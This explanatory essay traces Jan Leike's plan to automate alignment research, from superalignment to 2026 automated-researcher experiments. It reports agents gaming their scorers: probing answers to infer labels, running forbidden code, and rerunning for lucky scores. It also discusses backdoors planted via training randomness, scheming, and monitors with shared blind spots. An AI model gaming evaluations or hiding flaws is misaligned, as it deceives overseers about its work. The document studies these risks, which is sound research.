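An alignment tax is the extra expense or lost performance that comes with aligning a system. In 2018, Leike and his co-authors wanted this tax to be close to zero, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned agents. The tax matters less for an AI researcher used inside a laboratory, which doesn't have to compete with other products. Leike told AXRP that the real alternative is hiring more people, which is hard to do on a large scale. But if the AI researcher invents an alignment technique for commercial systems, that technique's alignment tax will matter as much as it did in 2018.

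The system can also be simpler than an agent that runs a company. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that it wouldn't need internet access, persistent memory or long-term goals. It could do small jobs, such as reading a new paper and suggesting further experiments. A person can say immediately whether a suggestion looks promising, so training doesn't require waiting years to see how the research turns out. Filan doubted that small jobs would be enough, since choosing the next experiment seems to require understanding the whole project. Leike replied that the system could be given the broader goals in its instructions and still be rewarded for each suggestion separately.

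### Superalignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI gave the plan a large team and a four-year deadline. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced that they would lead the team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be spent over the four years.

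The first objective was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", the same thing Leike had called an MVP. The final goal was more ambitious than in 2022, because the team also intended to use this researcher to solve the larger problem before the deadline. Leike gave AXRP a rough timetable. After two years the team should know which techniques could align the AI researcher, and after three it should have mostly finished building it. That left about a year for the researcher to help align superintelligence. The schedule depended on someone developing a capable enough model. His team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough to be very useful.

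Recursive reward modeling was now a smaller part of the plan. It was one form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge well unaided. The team also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside models. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had admitted to investing too little in interpretability and robustness (reliable behaviour in unusual or hostile conditions). Leike wanted to keep some of these methods out of training, so that they could serve as an independent check on whether a model was honest or only pretending to be. To test the checks, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether it could detect them.

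Another part of the programme was generalization, the way a model applies what it has learned to new cases. While scalable oversight is meant to help people judge harder tasks, researchers studying generalization try to find out whether a model trained on tasks people can judge will also behave well on tasks they can't. In December 2022 Leike had warned that developers who relied on generalization without evaluating the results would be "flying blind", because they wouldn't know when it had stopped working. By July 2023 he hoped that researchers could understand and improve it, and perhaps use it to cross-check a model on difficult tasks where it might be deceiving them.

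The team studied this through weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model plays the part of the human supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. They then test whether the larger model copies the mistakes or does better than its teacher. For comparison, they also train the larger model on correct labels. The result is a fraction:

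performance gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the small model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the small model)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one is right 90% of the time after training on correct labels. If the larger model reaches 80% using only the small model's labels, it has recovered 20 of the 30 percentage points between them, or two thirds of the gap. Recovering a large share suggests that weak supervision can draw out abilities the stronger model already has. This is less certain to hold for people supervising a superhuman system, because people make different mistakes from a small model, and a superhuman system might learn to imitate human mistakes.

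The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024 and said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same work. In his July 2024 talk, he said he was most interested in supervising AI on hard tasks. He preferred this description of the problem to supervising an agent smarter than its overseers, though he considered the two roughly equivalent. He went on to co-lead Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and his own group studied how to align an automated alignment researcher, using scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have since tested such researchers on failures that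 existing benchmarks can measure, including deception and jailbreaks.

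## Can people judge alignment research well enough for the plan to work?

Leike's plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad, with help from AI assistants. He argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that this is easier than doing the research. The dispute is mostly about which kinds of research this is true for.

### The case for easy judging

Leike added everyday cases to the 2018 paper's comparison with P and NP. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies put far less effort into assessing employees than the employees put into their work. Leike reasoned that if these assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better.

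Leike's closest evidence came from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

Agreement of 77% is less impressive when compared with chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). With the same acceptance rate and 77% agreement, each would still reject almost half of the papers the other accepted. So reviewers can detect quality with about 1% of the effort, but they are unreliable about individual papers. They can also agree and both be wrong. Leike claimed only that the figures suggested alignment research is easier to judge.

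He also argued that human researchers need the same ability, because if nobody can recognise a good alignment proposal, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith qualified this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). People judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague, including whether that person is honestly trying to do good research. That kind of evidence may be harder to get about an AI system, so people would have to rely more on the work itself.

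Leike accepted that judging is sometimes harder than producing. For example, writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Work designed to mislead is a more serious exception. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour) in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Reviewers also might not dare to run suspicious code to test it, and Leike thought rewriting the program could then be easier than finding the flaw.

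### When good ideas are rare

Even an accurate judge can approve mostly bad work. Suppose an AI researcher produces 1,000 ideas, 10 of them good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. The judge then approves 9 good ideas and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of the approved ideas are good.

A second judge with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would raise this to about 77%, while one who made the same mistakes as the first would leave it at 15%. A stricter judge who approved only half of the good ideas but just 1 in 1,000 bad ones would also help, letting through 5 good ideas and about 1 bad one. Leike preferred that trade-off, writing in the discussion of his MVP post that rejecting good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones, because more computing power can produce more proposals.

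In the same discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that choosing research because it looks promising to a judge also favours research that fools the judge. In the example, 5% is the approval rate for ordinary bad ideas. An AI system trained to win the judge's approval could learn which bad ideas get through, and the rate would rise.

Paul Christiano thought the danger depended on the field. In mathematics it is much easier to recognise a good result than to find one, and Christiano placed alignment somewhere in the middle among fields on this measure. He expected fooling the judge to be easier than doing good work if reviews were short, but thought good work would quickly become easier with long reviews and well-informed critics. He called AI help with alignment a significant part of his optimism, but still considered it about equally important for people to work on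 alignment themselves.

Leike replied to Wentworth that ordinary reward modeling would be enough to build the MVP if people could reliably reject bad alignment proposals on their own, but he thought they probably couldn't. He argued that his plan needed only the weaker claim that people with AI assistants are better at judging proposals than at producing them. The experiments with AI critics show that assistants help people notice flaws in summaries and short programs, but these are much simpler than an alignment proposal.

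### Flaws and knowledge that nobody can explain

An assistant can fail even if it is honest and capable. In debate experiments, researchers had found arguments so long and tangled that an honest debater might know the conclusion was wrong without being able to identify the faulty step. Leike discussed a version of this problem with prime numbers. To refute the claim that a huge number is prime, a debater might have to find a divisor, which can take an impractical amount of work. Yet quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding one.

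For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. Leike replied that an assistant could explain such a test to people, who could then accept the result as evidence. That works for primes because mathematicians understand why the test is valid.

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder case in their work on "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagined an AI system that designs a new drug and can predict in detail how drugs affect the body, but can't explain its predictions. An equally capable assistant can't explain whether the drug is safe either, and a human trial might miss side effects that take years to appear. Leike agreed that recursive reward modeling wouldn't work well here.

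Leike proposed rejecting work that lacks evidence people can check, even if it might be right. This protects them from unsupported claims but wastes some good research. Leike thought a project to automate alignment research could tolerate this loss, and that better interpretability tools might reduce it. The remaining danger is that flawed evidence could convince both the person and the assistant.

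### Goals that differ from the reward

Even perfect judgments might not produce an AI system with the right goals. In a 2020 survey of alignment proposals, Evan Hubinger assessed whether each one rewards the right behaviour (outer alignment) and whether the trained system pursues what the reward was meant to encourage (inner alignment). A system could pursue a different goal that earns high reward during training, and then behave badly in new circumstances. Hubinger noted that recursive reward modeling can teach an agent long tasks, but that this might mean giving up myopia, a safety property of systems that pursue only their immediate task.

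In 2022 Leike had seen no convincing example of this problem emerging in a language model. He thought people could handle it by continuing to evaluate the system and retraining it when they noticed its behaviour going wrong. To do this, they need a reward they can trust in the new circumstances and some way to prevent disasters before the retraining takes effect. His approach therefore still depends on good evaluation, and it gives little protection against a system that behaves well until nobody can correct it.

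Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the related objection that any system able to do good alignment research must be so good at planning that it would already be dangerous. Leike gave a theorem prover as a counterexample. It could speed up mathematical alignment work, and a simple program could check every proof. But much alignment research doesn't produce proofs that could be checked this way.

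### Would AI development speed up too?

Most of the daily work of Leike's team at OpenAI was ordinary machine learning, such as writing code and training models. An AI system that could take over this work could also help build more powerful AI, leaving less time to align it. Leike replied that companies would automate machine learning research anyway, and that once they had, they could move computing power from that work to alignment whenever their alignment methods were inadequate. This would make it easier for a company to put more computing power into alignment, but wouldn't ensure that it did.

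Leike also suggested focusing on tasks that help alignment in particular, such as deciding which problems are worth working on. But he added that he would least like to entrust this part of the work to a model whose alignment was in doubt. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at advancing AI before it made progress on alignment.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute gave a reason to expect alignment to fall behind capabilities. AI systems improve fastest on tasks where they can safely try something, see the outcome and adjust. Alignment research may offer fewer such tasks, because releasing a powerful system to find out whether it is aligned could be catastrophic.

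### Research with a score

Carlsmith divided research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether it improves a number. In most empirical science, they also have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for AI safety, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work and hoped that it would produce better ways of judging the conceptual work.

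Anthropic's 2026 experiments started with a problem that could be scored numerically. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, in which a larger model has to learn from a smaller model's unreliable labels. The models being trained had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents thought of ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings. Leike was one of the researchers running the study.

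Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on math and coding data, while another of their methods worked only on math. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspected it had applied the method badly.

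The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so an agent could change one answer, see whether the score rose, and work out the correct label. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, though they were supposed to learn this from the smaller model's labels. Wen and colleagues tried to close the loopholes, but the agents found new ones.

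The team said that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's assumption, although the team gave no timings and already knew from the scores which ideas seemed to work.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of problems. Each team of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small language models to avoid one of ten failures, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

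The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions.

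The agents improved the combined score for all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always did better in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the responses. However, scores for following instructions dropped for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the statistical margin the researchers allowed.

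For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience worked for up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their results while the people could not revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck.

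The test closest to Leike's plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved repeating a run to get a lucky score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The monitor that checked the agents' code before each run was also built on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

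These are strong results for automated research, but they provide little evidence about how well people judge research with AI assistance. Benchmark scores and AI judges determined which methods were better. People chose the benchmarks, and read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. In recursive reward modeling, people would instead use AI assistants to judge the research itself.

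The agents in the August study also had much more freedom than the limited system Leike described in 2022, which wouldn't need to run arbitrary code. They wrote training programs, searched the web and kept notes between sessions. Removing internet access made no detectable difference in one comparison, but the agents couldn't have done these experiments without running code. Leike's original safeguards would therefore allow an AI system to suggest research, but not to carry it out in this way.

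### Research without a score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on judgments that no benchmark can settle. Before releasing a new AI system, developers need to estimate how likely it is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal. Because they can't safely release it to find out, they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much they can infer from it about the new system. Experts may disagree about this, and all of them may be biased in the same direction.

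This can go wrong even if the AI researcher isn't scheming. If people train it on their approval, it will learn to avoid the errors they notice and may keep making the ones they miss. Some of its errors may also be unlike human ones. In one hypothetical example, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

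The evidence can also mislead even when every result is correct. Suppose people initially think a new system has a 50% chance of scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same experiment, they count as only one result, and the chance falls only to 33%. Papers written by copies of the same AI model could share assumptions that are harder to spot than a shared experiment.

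Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, doubted that recursive reward modeling or debate could solve this. Assistants can split up a safety assessment, but somebody still has to decide how relevant each experiment is and how much the results overlap. Splitting it up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggested testing this by having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. This would test Leike's assumption much more directly than improving a benchmark score does.

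### Leike's current view

Leike has become more optimistic about the plan, though he doesn't claim to have solved this problem. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that deception and cheating in new models had made him nervous in early 2025, but fairly simple training had greatly reduced them by the end of the year. By then Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, and he thought an automated alignment researcher was "in sight".

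He also reported little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, even though his team had spent much of 2025 on them. He no longer thought this had to delay automation, since researchers could start with problems whose results can be scored. To make up for an AI system's poor judgment about which ideas are promising, they could let it try many and repeat the most interesting experiments. Repeating an experiment can show that a result was luck, but not whether the experiment measures the right thing.

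Jacob Pfau, who later worked with Bowkis on the 2026 paper, warned in a comment on Leike's post that similar AI models could make the same subtle errors throughout a field. Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expected people to keep checking the important results for some time and to correct shared errors by changing the models' instructions, though they would first have to notice the errors.

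In April 2026 Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. His team had given its agents the weak-to-strong problem for that reason, since a good solution could help people train AI researchers for work that people can supervise only weakly. So far, researchers have tested the agents' solutions only on problems with known correct answers. Using a solution to train an AI system for research that nobody can score would mean trusting the solution to generalize, and in 2022 Leike had warned against relying on generalization without a way to check the results.
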